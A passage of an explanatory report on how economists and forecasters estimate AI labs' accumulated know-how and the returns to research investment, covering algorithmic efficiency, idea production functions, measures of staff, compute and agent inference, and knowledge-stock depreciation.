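# Measuring the accumulated know-how of AI labs and forecasting the returns to research investment

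## What an AI lab accumulates and how research adds to it

AI labs are the companies and research groups that train large AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A lab's know-how is everything it has learned that lets it build better models from the same chips, data and money, including its methods, code, recipes for data and the skill of its staff. Economists who study research and development treat this kind of learning as capital that past research built up and present research adds to. Nobody can observe know-how directly, so forecasters infer it from what goes into research, from papers and patents, and from how well the resulting models perform. They then try to estimate how much further progress an additional dollar or researcher will produce.

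If two labs spend the same amount on the same chips and one ends up with a better model, what does that lab have that the other lacks?

Meta offers a near-example, in which the weaker lab is Meta itself at an earlier date. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the company spent nine months rebuilding its system for pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Meta changed the model's architecture, the optimization procedure that adjusts its parameters, and the selection of data. To measure the gain, it trained a series of small models, fitted a scaling law (a curve that relates performance to the amount of computing used in training) and compared how many arithmetic operations the old and new recipes need to reach the same performance. The new recipe needs less than a tenth of the operations that Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous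 model, needed.

The figure is Meta's own, extrapolated from small runs, and covers only pretraining. It also doesn't separate Meta's discoveries from what Meta learned that rivals already knew. But the comparison is in operations, so better chips can't explain the difference, and if the claim is even roughly right, the difference comes from know-how.

Real labs rarely spend the same amount. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025 and found systematic differences in efficiency between developers. At the frontier, though, they attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance differences to the amount of training compute. Know-how mattered more among smaller models, where some developers needed far less compute than others to reach the same score.

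### The forms know-how takes

Mertens and colleagues suggest that a developer's private advantage may come from fine-tuning strategies, good datasets, "teacher" models whose outputs help train other models, or engineering excellence. These differ greatly in how easily a rival could acquire them.

| Form of know-how | Can a rival copy it? | Can a lab buy it? | How does a lab lose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
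| Published methods | Yes, by reading, though using them well takes skill | No need | Better methods replace them |
| Private methods | By rediscovery, or through leaks and departing staff | Mostly by hiring people who know them | Nobody writes them down and the people leave |
| Code and infrastructure | If the files leak or the lab releases them | The generic part, yes | New chips and new architectures outdate it |
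| Data recipes | With difficulty, since the finished model reveals little of them | The data often, the recipe seldom | Old mixtures stop suiting new models |
| Staff skill | No, each person has to learn it | By hiring | Departures, lack of practice |
| Organisation | Hardly, and the lab itself may not know why it works | Perhaps by buying the whole company | Reorganisation and turnover |
| Trained models that help build the next | Fully if the lab releases the weights, partly by training on the outputs | Access, for a fee | Newer models overtake them |

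*Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) distinguishes between what a firm can buy and what it has to build. A firm can hire generic labour and acquire a particular technology, but firm-specific skill grows only on the job, and the capability to keep doing good research comes from years of consistent policy. Similarly, an AI lab can rent chips, license data and hire away a well-known researcher, but it can't buy a team that has already worked through the failures of several large training runs together.

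Two of the paper's other observations seem to fit AI labs well, although it offers no evidence about software. The first is that stocks of know-how depend on each other. A lab with poor infrastructure runs fewer experiments and so learns less about methods, however clever its researchers. The second is that a firm may own a valuable capability without being able to identify what produced it, which makes imitation hard even for a rival with full access. Data seems to be one area where companies now try to organise the accumulation of know-how deliberately. Fortune (2026) reported that a second unit at Meta works alongside its superintelligence group on what an internal memo called a "data engine" for improving models.

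### Stock and flow, one lab and the whole field

Dierickx and Cool compare know-how to water in a bathtub. The water level is the knowledge stock, a single number meant to represent accumulated know-how at a given moment. Research spending flows in through the tap, and obsolescence drains out through a leak. A manager can open the tap quickly, but the level takes time to rise, so a lab that doubles its research budget this year may barely have changed its knowledge stock.

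The same paper also argues that a given rate of research spending, kept up over some period, adds more to the stock of know-how than twice the rate over half the period. It compares this to business students, who learn less in one year than they would in two, even if the school doubles every input except time. On this view, crash programmes produce less know-how per dollar. The paper's supporting evidence comes from 1960s studies, so the claim is only a reasonable prior for AI labs.

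The field's stock of know-how is everything that anyone knows about building models. One lab's stock is the part that lab can use, which consists of its own secrets and whatever public knowledge its staff have absorbed. Findings move between the two when labs publish or researchers change jobs, but this exchange sometimes stops. For example, The Decoder noted that Muse Spark was Meta's first model without open weights, meaning that outsiders cannot download the numbers that make up the model and study or build on them.

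The field's stock of know-how counts each trick once, even if five labs know it, so it is not the sum of the labs' stocks. This follows from a property of ideas that Jones (2019) explains in *Paul Romer*, a review of the work that won Romer a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics. Romer divided all goods into objects and ideas. Objects are rival, so a chip running one lab's experiment can't run another lab's at the same moment. Ideas are nonrival, which means any number of people can use the same one at once without using it up.

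If a researcher at a lab finds a training method that halves the compute a run needs, the method saves $5 million on a $10 million run and $500 million on a $1 billion run, and nobody has to invent it again. Jones makes the general argument using factories. With the same designs, doubling the buildings, workers and materials doubles output, so doubling them and also improving the designs more than doubles it.

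Staff skill is rival. Jones (2004) points out in *Growth and Ideas* that a scientist can't work on two projects at the same time, even though two scientists can use the same chip design. A trained model's skill is nonrival because its weights are a file that a lab can copy, but the chips that run the copies are rival and limit how many can run at once. Nonrival ideas can still be restricted or lost. Patents and secrecy keep people from using ideas that they could in principle share, and whole societies have forgotten some. Jones mentions the concrete of ancient Rome, which later builders had to reinvent.

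### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

To use know-how in calculations, forecasters need a number that rises when a lab learns something. They usually use algorithmic efficiency, A, which is the inverse of the training compute a lab needs to reach a fixed level of capability. Training compute, T, is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. If a lab can reach the same capability with half the compute, A has doubled.

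*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple version, in which the fixed level is the prediction error of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The training time needed to reach that error fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. So A rose 700-fold on this measure, doubling about every nine months.

A times T is effective compute. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the term for the total computing budget when software improvements are counted as extra hardware. If training compute grows fourfold in a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. Multiplying the two treats them as interchangeable, which is right only if better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale.

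A is a proxy for know-how and leaves some of it out. A lab may have learned things that will help only with its next generation of models, and A, measured at today's fixed capability level, won't capture them. There is also a problem of units, because doubling A may not mean doubling knowledge in any meaningful sense.

### The idea production function

What remains is the link from effort to progress. Forecasters mostly take it from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, who wrote about whole economies. Earlier models implied that more researchers would mean permanently faster growth, and Jones argued that the record of industrialised countries contradicted them. His modified equation, with A now read as algorithmic efficiency, is

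$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta \, R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

The left side is the flow, or how much A rises per year. R is research effort, the combined yearly input of people, experimental compute (computing used to test ideas rather than to train the released model) and AI systems that work as researchers. The constant θ only sets the units. The exponents λ and 1 − β are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input, with other inputs held fixed.

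λ governs what happens when a lab puts more effort in at one moment. At λ = 1, twice the effort yields twice the findings. Usually one expects less, because teams chase the same idea without knowing it, and because some experiments can't start until others have finished. At λ = 0.5, twice the effort yields only 1.41 times the findings. The crash programme from the bathtub drops out of the same exponent: with λ = 0.5, twice the effort for half the time achieves about 71 percent as much, if one counts progress in units of A to the power β, the units in which a fixed effort makes steady progress.

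β governs what happens as the stock grows, and it is easy to misread. Jones describes two opposite forces. Earlier discoveries make today's researchers more productive, since they stand on their predecessors' shoulders. But researchers also tend to find the easy ideas first, as in a fishing pond where each catch leaves fewer fish. If β is above 1, the pond wins outright, and a fixed research staff adds less to A each year than it did the year before. If β lies between 0 and 1, shoulders win in absolute terms and lose in percentage terms. With β = 0.5, say, a fourfold rise in A doubles what the same staff adds per year. But A is now four times as large, so its percentage growth has halved. This is what economists mean by ideas getting harder to find, and any β above zero produces it.

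At β = 0 and λ = 1 the equation reduces to Romer's earlier model, in which doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. Whatever the values of β and λ, the equation has no term for know-how lost through forgetting or staff turnover, so A can grow more slowly but never fall.

### Returns to research

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, written g_A:

$$g_A = \theta \, R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

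Now let research effort grow at a steady rate g_R, and suppose that A grows steadily as well. Then the left side is constant, and the right side has to be constant too. The push from rising effort must exactly offset the drag from harder ideas, so λ g_R = β g_A. Rearranging,

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_R = r \, g_R$$

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) set out this derivation in *Estimating Idea Production* and call r = λ/β the returns to research. r is the number of times A doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of R. If A's growth rate departs from its steady-state value of r times g_R, it tends to return there. When A grows more slowly than this, rising research effort outweighs the drag and growth speeds up; when A grows faster, the drag outweighs the rise in effort and growth slows.

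If a lab triples its research effort every year, A grows by a factor of 3^r each year, because the growth rates in the formula are logarithmic.

| Returns to research (r) | Yearly growth of A | Doubling time of A | Rise in A over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7-fold | 15 months | 5-fold |
| 1 | 3-fold | 7.6 months | 27-fold |
| 2 | 9-fold | 3.8 months | 729-fold |

The inputs are the same in every row, with research effort rising 27-fold by the end of the third year, but the outcomes differ by a factor of 140.

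The formula holds for steady growth, but forecasters often care most about what happens when growth stops being steady. Suppose r = 1 and A has been tripling yearly, and then funding levels off and R stays flat. If λ and β both equal 1, A rises 4.3-fold over the next three years, compared with 27-fold if R had kept growing at its old pace. If λ and β both equal 0.5, r is still 1, but A rises 7-fold. A forecaster therefore needs only r while inputs keep growing at their old pace, but needs λ and β separately once that pace changes. The value r = 1 also matters if AI systems take over the research, because in the simplest model it is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs.

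A forecaster therefore has to measure R, measure A, and estimate r from the two. These tasks are linked because the quick estimate of r is the exponential growth rate of A divided by that of R. If both triple every year, r is 1. If effort only doubled, for example because half of the new hires worked in sales, the same growth in A would imply an r of about 1.6. If effort quadrupled, r would be about 0.8.

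## Staff, compute and spending as measures of research effort

The quick estimate of r needs a growth rate for research effort, which no lab publishes. Forecasters have to work from data vendors' headcounts, leaked accounts, disclosures of electrical power, and the filings of two publicly traded Chinese labs. From these they have to estimate growth rates for staff, experimental compute and the AI systems that labs now use as researchers, and then combine the three inputs, which have no common unit.

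### Staff

Staff should be the easiest of the three to measure. Total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) found the same range for OpenAI and Anthropic over 2022–2024, using headcounts from PitchBook, a vendor of private-company data. The difference within this range compounds, so after two years a lab would be four times as large at the low end and nine times as large at the high end.

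Some of the uncertainty comes from disagreement about how many people work at OpenAI. Since the end of 2023, press reports have put its headcount at about half the figure from market-research firms. This gap affects estimates of growth because it opened in the middle of the period that forecasters care about, rather than staying constant throughout.

A bigger problem is that R should count only researchers, but the vendors count all employees. PitchBook doesn't separate research and engineering staff from operations and product staff. Whitfill and Wu assume that the ratio between the two groups stayed constant, in which case headcount and the number of researchers would grow at the same rate. This assumption is hard to believe for OpenAI, which started as a nonprofit and spent nearly $6 billion on sales and marketing in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $34 billion last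 year*. Suppose a lab grows in two years from 1,000 people, 60 percent of them researchers, to 4,000 people, 40 percent of them researchers. Its headcount has doubled each year, but its number of researchers has grown only about 1.6-fold a year.

The labs also define their own categories loosely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses "researcher" for any member of the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. That may be the right definition for measuring R, since someone who keeps the cluster running contributes to findings. But in a headcount, a new graduate still counts as much as a veteran of several large training runs.

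### Experimental compute

Public databases of AI models record the compute used to train each released model (training compute, T), which is a poor guide to how much compute a lab uses for research. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only about 10 percent of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

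The $5 billion figure is uncertain. It is based on press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on compute to train models and $1 billion on research compute "amortized" over several years. The amortized amount is an accounting entry and may not match what OpenAI bought that year, and Epoch AI says its meaning isn't entirely clear. The two amounts also add up to $4 billion, not $5 billion. If the true total were $4 billion, final runs would account for about 12 percent of it, which is still a small share.

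Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether OpenAI was unusual by examining MiniMax and Z.ai, the two Chinese labs whose stock-market filings disclose R&D compute spending. To price the final runs, they divided the operations in each run by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplied the resulting chip-hours by the hourly rent. They assumed that chips run at 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed during pretraining and rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour. They estimated that final runs made up 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 6 to 24 percent.

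These are shares of dollars. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and people stop to debug them. If experiments achieve half the utilisation of final runs, OpenAI's ratio of nine to one in dollars becomes 4.5 to one in operations. Experimental compute grows as fast as T only if the ratio stays the same from year to year. The data cover three labs, each observed once, so a forecaster can't safely assume that it does.

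One could instead start from all the chips a lab uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates this total for five developers at the end of 2025, in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
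| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between the AI lab and other uses. OpenAI has disclosed that its electrical power was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Since power tripled each year, Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity quadrupled each year.

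But much of that capacity serves customers. In 2024, R&D accounted for about 70 percent of OpenAI's compute spending. In 2025, the company divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference (running finished models). If total compute quadrupled while the R&D share fell from 70 to 50 percent, R&D compute grew a bit less than threefold, so using total compute to measure research effort would overstate its growth.

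Spending has the same problem, and the falling price of computing adds another. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If a growing share of compute spending goes to serving customers, these rates overstate the growth of research compute. Falling prices make the rates understate it, because each dollar buys more operations than it did a year earlier. Nobody outside the labs knows which error is larger.

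Cunningham and colleagues use the growth of the world's installed AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year, rather than lab-level data. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* is that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The two figures are compatible because the first measures the installed total and the second measures new sales. But if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth of the total must slow towards that rate.

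Even a perfect count of chips does not measure how useful the experiments are. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable class of model, for security reasons. In the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent within a week, but increases for other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. Measured compute therefore changed little, although researchers were presumably running experiments they had ranked lower the week before.

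### Inference used for research

For AI systems that work as researchers, the relevant input is the inference compute they run on. Cunningham and colleagues list its share of research spending as "No data available". The little information that has come out is nearly all from OpenAI and from the summer of 2026.

OpenAI announced in its July launch post for GPT-5.6 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues quote this figure, but it is hard to use without knowing the share itself. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it can't exceed 100 percent. It could have risen from 0.01 to 1 percent, which would barely change R, or from 0.5 to 50 percent, which would be a major change in how the lab does research.

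OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August the median member of its research organisation, ranked by agent usage, was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the 90th percentile user more than $7,000. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, describes the accompanying chart: the median stays near zero through February, reaches about $150 in June and rises steeply from late July. He guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates from a fit to the usage data that spending by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling about every month.

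Over 250 working days a year, $600 a day is $150,000 and $7,000 a day is $1.75 million, so spending on inference is no longer small compared with salaries, at least for the heavier users. These amounts are based on the API prices that outside customers pay, and OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower. But the API price may be the better measure if OpenAI could have sold the same capacity to customers.

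Quantities are even harder to measure. OpenAI reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation, up from less than one before June. But an hour of agent work is not equivalent to an hour of a researcher's work, and a person had to intervene at least once in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The amount of agent work that each computing operation supports also changes. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Counting operations therefore shows much slower growth in this input than counting the work that agents can do.

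### Adding unlike inputs

Researchers and chips are counted in different units, so a measure of research effort can combine their percentage growth instead, weighting each input's growth by the elasticity of R with respect to that input. Cunningham and colleagues derive these weights from the lab's budget.

Suppose a lab wants to reach some level of research effort as cheaply as possible. It will move money between staff, experiments and inference until the last dollar adds the same amount to R wherever the lab spends it. If the last dollar did more for experiments than for salaries, the lab could hire less, run more experiments and come out ahead. Call this common gain per dollar m. One more unit of input i costs its price p_i and so adds m p_i to R. The elasticity of R with respect to that input is then

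$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{\partial R}{\partial X_i}\,\frac{X_i}{R} = \frac{m\,p_i X_i}{R}$$

where X_i is the quantity of the input and p_i X_i is what the lab spends on it. The elasticities are therefore proportional to spending. If doubling every input doubles R, they also add up to one, so each elasticity equals the input's share of spending, S_i. (The "if" costs nothing, because R has no natural unit and the exponent λ in the idea production function absorbs any diminishing returns.) Growth of research effort is then the spend-weighted average

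$$g_R = \sum_i S_i\, g_i$$

with all growth rates in logarithms.

In this example, a lab spends invented shares of its research budget on staff (30 percent), experiments (60 percent) and inference (10 percent). In a year, staff doubles, experiments grow 3.3-fold and inference grows tenfold. The weighted sum of the logarithms is 0.3 × ln 2 + 0.6 × ln 3.3 + 0.1 × ln 10 = 1.15, so research effort has grown by a factor of e^1.15, or about 3.2. Averaging the multiples directly with the same weights would give 3.6, which is too high.

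If staff and experiments swap shares, R grows 2.7-fold. With A tripling each year, this raises the quick estimate of r from 0.95 to 1.09, past the threshold at which the simplest model predicts self-sustaining acceleration. The estimate is therefore sensitive to the shares, and there is little evidence on what they are.

Epoch AI has broken down spending at three labs. MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half. Excluding final training runs, based on Denain and Wu's shares, experiment compute makes up roughly 70 percent of combined spending on experiments and staff at both labs. This counts all staff as research staff, so the true share is probably higher. In Epoch AI's breakdown, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion on staff and everything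 else combined.

Compute's share of research spending may be different at OpenAI than at a Chinese lab. The Decoder reported that OpenAI spent about $19 billion on R&D in 2025. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies a 2025 compute budget of about $17 billion. If half of that went to R&D, compute made up less than half of OpenAI's research spending. These figures come from different sources and may use different accounting, but they are reason to be cautious about applying a Chinese lab's spending shares to an American lab.

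The method also assumes that labs minimise costs. Cunningham and colleagues reply that if they don't, the shares still reflect what the lab believes about the value of each input. That seems right, except when inputs are rationed. If a lab would buy more chips at the going price but can't get them, its last dollar spent on chips is worth more than its last dollar spent on salaries, and compute's share of spending understates its elasticity.

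An input's share of the budget can also change quickly. If one input grows 100-fold in six months while the others perhaps double, its share will rise unless its price falls sharply. A forecaster can average the shares at the start and end of the period, but neither share is known for inference.

### Deflating total spending

A forecaster can calculate g_R, the growth rate of research inputs, without measuring each input separately. Growth in total research spending is growth in input prices plus growth in input quantities, so g_R equals the growth rate of spending minus that of input prices. The calculation needs only the lab's total research budget and a price index for its inputs. Statistical offices routinely adjust spending for prices in this way for whole economies.

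Cunningham and colleagues point out that no off-the-shelf price index is suitable for adjusting AI research spending, because the price of computing falls rapidly while wages do not. Suppose a lab's research spending triples. Staff make up 30 percent of it and their pay rises by 10 percent, while compute makes up 70 percent and its price per operation falls by 30 percent. An index weighted by these shares falls by about 20 percent, so research effort has grown 3.7-fold. Adjusting for general inflation of 3 percent instead would give 2.9-fold growth.

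Building an index requires data on what labs pay. Whitfill and Wu took average wages from financial statements where these existed, for DeepMind in 2014–2023 and OpenAI in 2016–2018. For the rest they estimated salaries from job postings, visa records and websites where employees report their pay, and assumed that salary is 40 percent of total compensation. For compute they used the rental rates of each lab's cloud provider and guessed which chips the lab had in a given year. An index also needs spending shares as weights, so it has the same problem as the previous method. Deflating spending requires lab budgets over several years, which are mostly unavailable.

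The price of compute for research is also hard to define, and whether it has risen or fallen depends on the unit chosen. The price of an operation has fallen, but researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, and those have become more expensive.

### Whether compute can replace researchers

Cost shares describe a lab near its present mix of inputs. If one input races ahead of the others, the result depends on how well it can stand in for them. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from the history of four labs. They write research effort as a function of research compute K and labour L with a constant elasticity of substitution σ:

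$$R = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)\,L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of compute. The parameter σ is the percentage by which a cost-minimising lab raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes one percent more expensive relative to compute. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ equals 1, the spending shares stay constant when prices change.

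If compute stays fixed, labour rises tenfold and γ is one half, research effort rises 4.6-fold with σ = 2.6, 3.2-fold with σ = 1 and only 1.8-fold with σ = 0.5. With σ = 0 it doesn't rise at all, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute. The value of σ also affects how much AI researchers could speed up progress on a fixed stock of chips.

If labs minimise costs, the function implies that the logarithm of compute per employee equals a constant plus σ times the logarithm of the wage relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu fitted this linear relationship to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, allowing each lab its own constant. They report 27 observations, one per lab and year, although the years they list for the four labs add up to 25. They estimated σ at 2.58, which suggests that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

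The second version of the model combines labour with the number of near-frontier experiments, defined as research compute divided by the compute of the lab's training runs. This adds training compute to the regression, and the estimate of σ drops to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ near zero would make experiments and researchers almost perfect complements.

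The reversal comes from how the price of compute is measured. The price of a single operation fell steeply relative to wages, while labs spent a growing share of their money on compute. When an input gains share as it gets relatively cheaper, the two inputs are substitutes, so this measure implies that compute and staff are substitutes. But training runs grew so fast that the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, compute gained share as it got relatively more expensive, which happens only when the inputs are complements.

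The choice of unit changes the measured value of R. In the invented example above, experiments grew 3.3-fold when counted in operations. If the size of frontier training runs also grew 3.3-fold, the number of frontier-sized experiments didn't grow, and research effort rose about 1.5-fold instead of 3.2-fold. With A tripling each year, r would then be 2.5 instead of 0.95.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every lab and year, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI in 2024 imply that research compute was about nine times training compute. If the true ratio was constant, the error changes only the constant in the regression and not the estimates, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

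The problem is worse in the second version. Research compute is fixed at a third of training compute, so the number of frontier experiments is constant by construction, as the paper concedes. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation. Once it cancels, the estimate of σ depends entirely on how headcount moved with relative wages, and the R² of 0.98 is much less impressive than it looks.

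The paper describes its robustness checks as qualitatively similar throughout. That is fair for the second version, whose estimates stay near or below zero. The first version's estimates vary more. They fall to 1.49 on data from 2020 onwards, with a standard error of about 0.7, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently, which is below 1 and therefore implies complements.

Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, citing data quality and uncertainty about whether bigger training runs require bigger experiments. Whitfill and Wu are coauthors of that paper, so they are partly assessing their own work. OpenAI's more recent figures are also inconclusive. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 as coding agents spread, which might mean that extra labour requires extra compute, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown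 a lot.

The cleanest test of whether labour and compute are complements would be for a lab to give teams randomly chosen amounts of each. Cunningham and colleagues propose this experiment and admit it is expensive. Using AI agents as the labour would make it cheaper. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and both. If neither doubling would help much alone but both together would help a lot, the inputs are complements.

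## Adding up past spending and papers into a stock

A lab's know-how comes from its research in earlier years as well as the current one. One way to estimate this knowledge stock is to add up each year's research effort and subtract whatever has gone out of date. Statisticians value a country's machines and buildings in much the same way, with the perpetual inventory method. *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth* (Griliches, 1979) laid out how to apply this approach to research, and most later work follows it.

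In its usual form, the stock W at the end of year t is

$$W_t = (1-\delta)\,W_{t-1} + I_t$$

where I_t is that year's research spending, adjusted for prices, and δ is the depreciation rate, the share of the old stock that drops out each year. If a lab starts the year with a stock of $100 million, loses 20 percent of it and spends $50 million on research, it ends the year with $130 million.

Griliches used a more general version that weights each past year separately, since research can take years to have its full effect. He acknowledged that the result is crude. It combines what staff know, what they have written down and what they pass on by word of mouth. Most of this is never sold, so it has no market price. Economists therefore add up what the research cost, which is why Griliches calls the stock an "input" measure. A year spent on a failed architecture adds as much to the stock as an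 equally expensive year in which the lab halves its training costs.

### What depreciation means for know-how

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, argue that knowledge doesn't wear out as machines do. They prefer to call δ an obsolescence rate, because a firm's research stops earning money when a rival brings out something better. Griliches adds leakage as another reason that research earns less over time. A training method that gave a lab a head start is worth less to it once three rivals also use the method, even though the lab still knows as much as before.

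Griliches expected knowledge to depreciate more slowly for society than for a single firm, because a lab whose knowledge leaks loses its advantage while the field still has the knowledge. He also noticed that much research spending only replaces existing knowledge. Suppose firms spend 50 percent of a product's original development cost to make one that is 10 percent better. A stock built from spending rises by 50 percent, while society's knowledge grows by perhaps 10 percent. The stock also overstates the growth in knowledge when several AI labs each pay to rediscover a trick that another lab is keeping secret.

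Economists conventionally set δ at 15 percent a year, but the evidence for any particular rate is poor. Hall (2005), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, applied two methods to the same panel of American manufacturers. Depreciation was near zero when estimated from the firms' output and 20 to 40 percent when estimated from their stock-market value.

Li and Hall (2016), in *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital*, inferred depreciation rates for ten research-intensive industries by assuming that firms invest in research until the expected profit just covers the cost. Most of their rates are above 15 percent, but the estimates depend heavily on the assumed return on research. With a return of 8.9 percent, the rate for car makers was 56 percent in one dataset and 74 percent in another. When Li and Hall assumed a 1 percent return for car makers and aerospace firms, because both industries had been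 earning very little, the rates fell to between 7 and 15 percent.

Asking firms how long their research stays useful doesn't give a reliable answer either. Li and Hall describe two British surveys, a year apart, in which the median answer was six years. But when the same person answered for the same company both times, the two answers differed by 3.9 years on average.

Depreciation may also have sped up. Ando and colleagues find that the marginal return to research in American manufacturing has doubled since the 1970s, although interest rates and the after-tax cost of research both fell. They conclude that research must now become obsolete faster, because firms would otherwise have invested more until the return came down. They argue that rivals' research causes this obsolescence. If so, it is presumably fast among AI labs, and 20 to 40 percent a year seems a reasonable guess.

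All these estimates concern how quickly research stops earning money, which is different from how quickly an organisation loses know-how. A lab could lose the only two people who understand its data pipeline while its current model keeps selling. If, for example, 15 percent of staff leave each year and half of what they know is neither written down nor shared, the lab loses about 7.5 percent of its staff's knowledge each year. Rapid hiring has a similar effect. If a lab doubles its headcount every year, at least half its staff have been there for less than a year, and keeping its know-how depends on how well the rest can teach them.

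### A lab whose spending triples

For a fast-growing lab, fortunately, the choice of δ makes little difference. Suppose research spending has tripled every year for a long time. Last year's spending was a third of this year's, the year before's was a ninth, and so on, so without depreciation the stock is

$$I\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots\right) = 1.5\,I$$

If a lab's research spending triples each year, two thirds of its total spending to date falls in the latest year. With 20 percent annual depreciation, earlier spending counts for less, and the stock is about 1.36 times the latest year's spending. If spending grows by a factor G each year and the depreciation rate is δ, the stock is G/(G − 1 + δ) times the latest year's spending.

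| Yearly growth of spending | Stock with no depreciation | With 20 percent | With 40 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 percent | 31 | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 2-fold | 2.0 | 1.67 | 1.43 |
| 3-fold | 1.5 | 1.36 | 1.25 |
| 4-fold | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.18 |

The stocks are in multiples of the latest year's spending. The first row uses the growth rate of real research spending in the United States between 1968 and 2019. At that rate, the stock is thirteen times as large with no depreciation as with 40 percent annual depreciation. For a lab that triples its spending every year, it is only 20 percent larger.

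Researchers also can't estimate δ from such data. When spending grows steadily, the stock is a constant multiple of current spending, and δ changes only the size of that multiple. Depreciation rates of zero and 40 percent therefore give two series that differ by a constant factor, which the constant term in a regression on logarithms absorbs. Both regressions fit equally well and give the same elasticity. Ando and colleagues confirm this for ordinary firms, getting about the same elasticity from lagged spending as from a carefully built stock when research spending grows at a roughly constant rate.

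The delay before research becomes usable affects the size of the stock far more than depreciation. Li and Hall use a delay of two years, close to the average that firms reported in an American survey in 2010. If a lab triples its spending each year and its findings take two years to become usable, its usable stock is a ninth of what it would be with no delay. Research at AI labs presumably becomes usable sooner, but even a six-month delay would shrink the stock by a factor of 1.7. As with δ, the factor is constant while growth is steady, so it changes the level of the stock but not its growth rate.

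By these calculations, ranking labs by accumulated know-how would give nearly the same order as ranking them by current spending. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If research spending grew at the same rates and the stock did not depreciate, Anthropic's stock would be 1.33 times its current yearly spending and OpenAI's would be 1.5 times. OpenAI would therefore rank first unless Anthropic now outspent it by more than an eighth. A stock built this way can correct the order of two labs with similar budgets, but it adds almost nothing to a comparison of labs whose budgets differ by half or more.

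### The stock inside the idea production function

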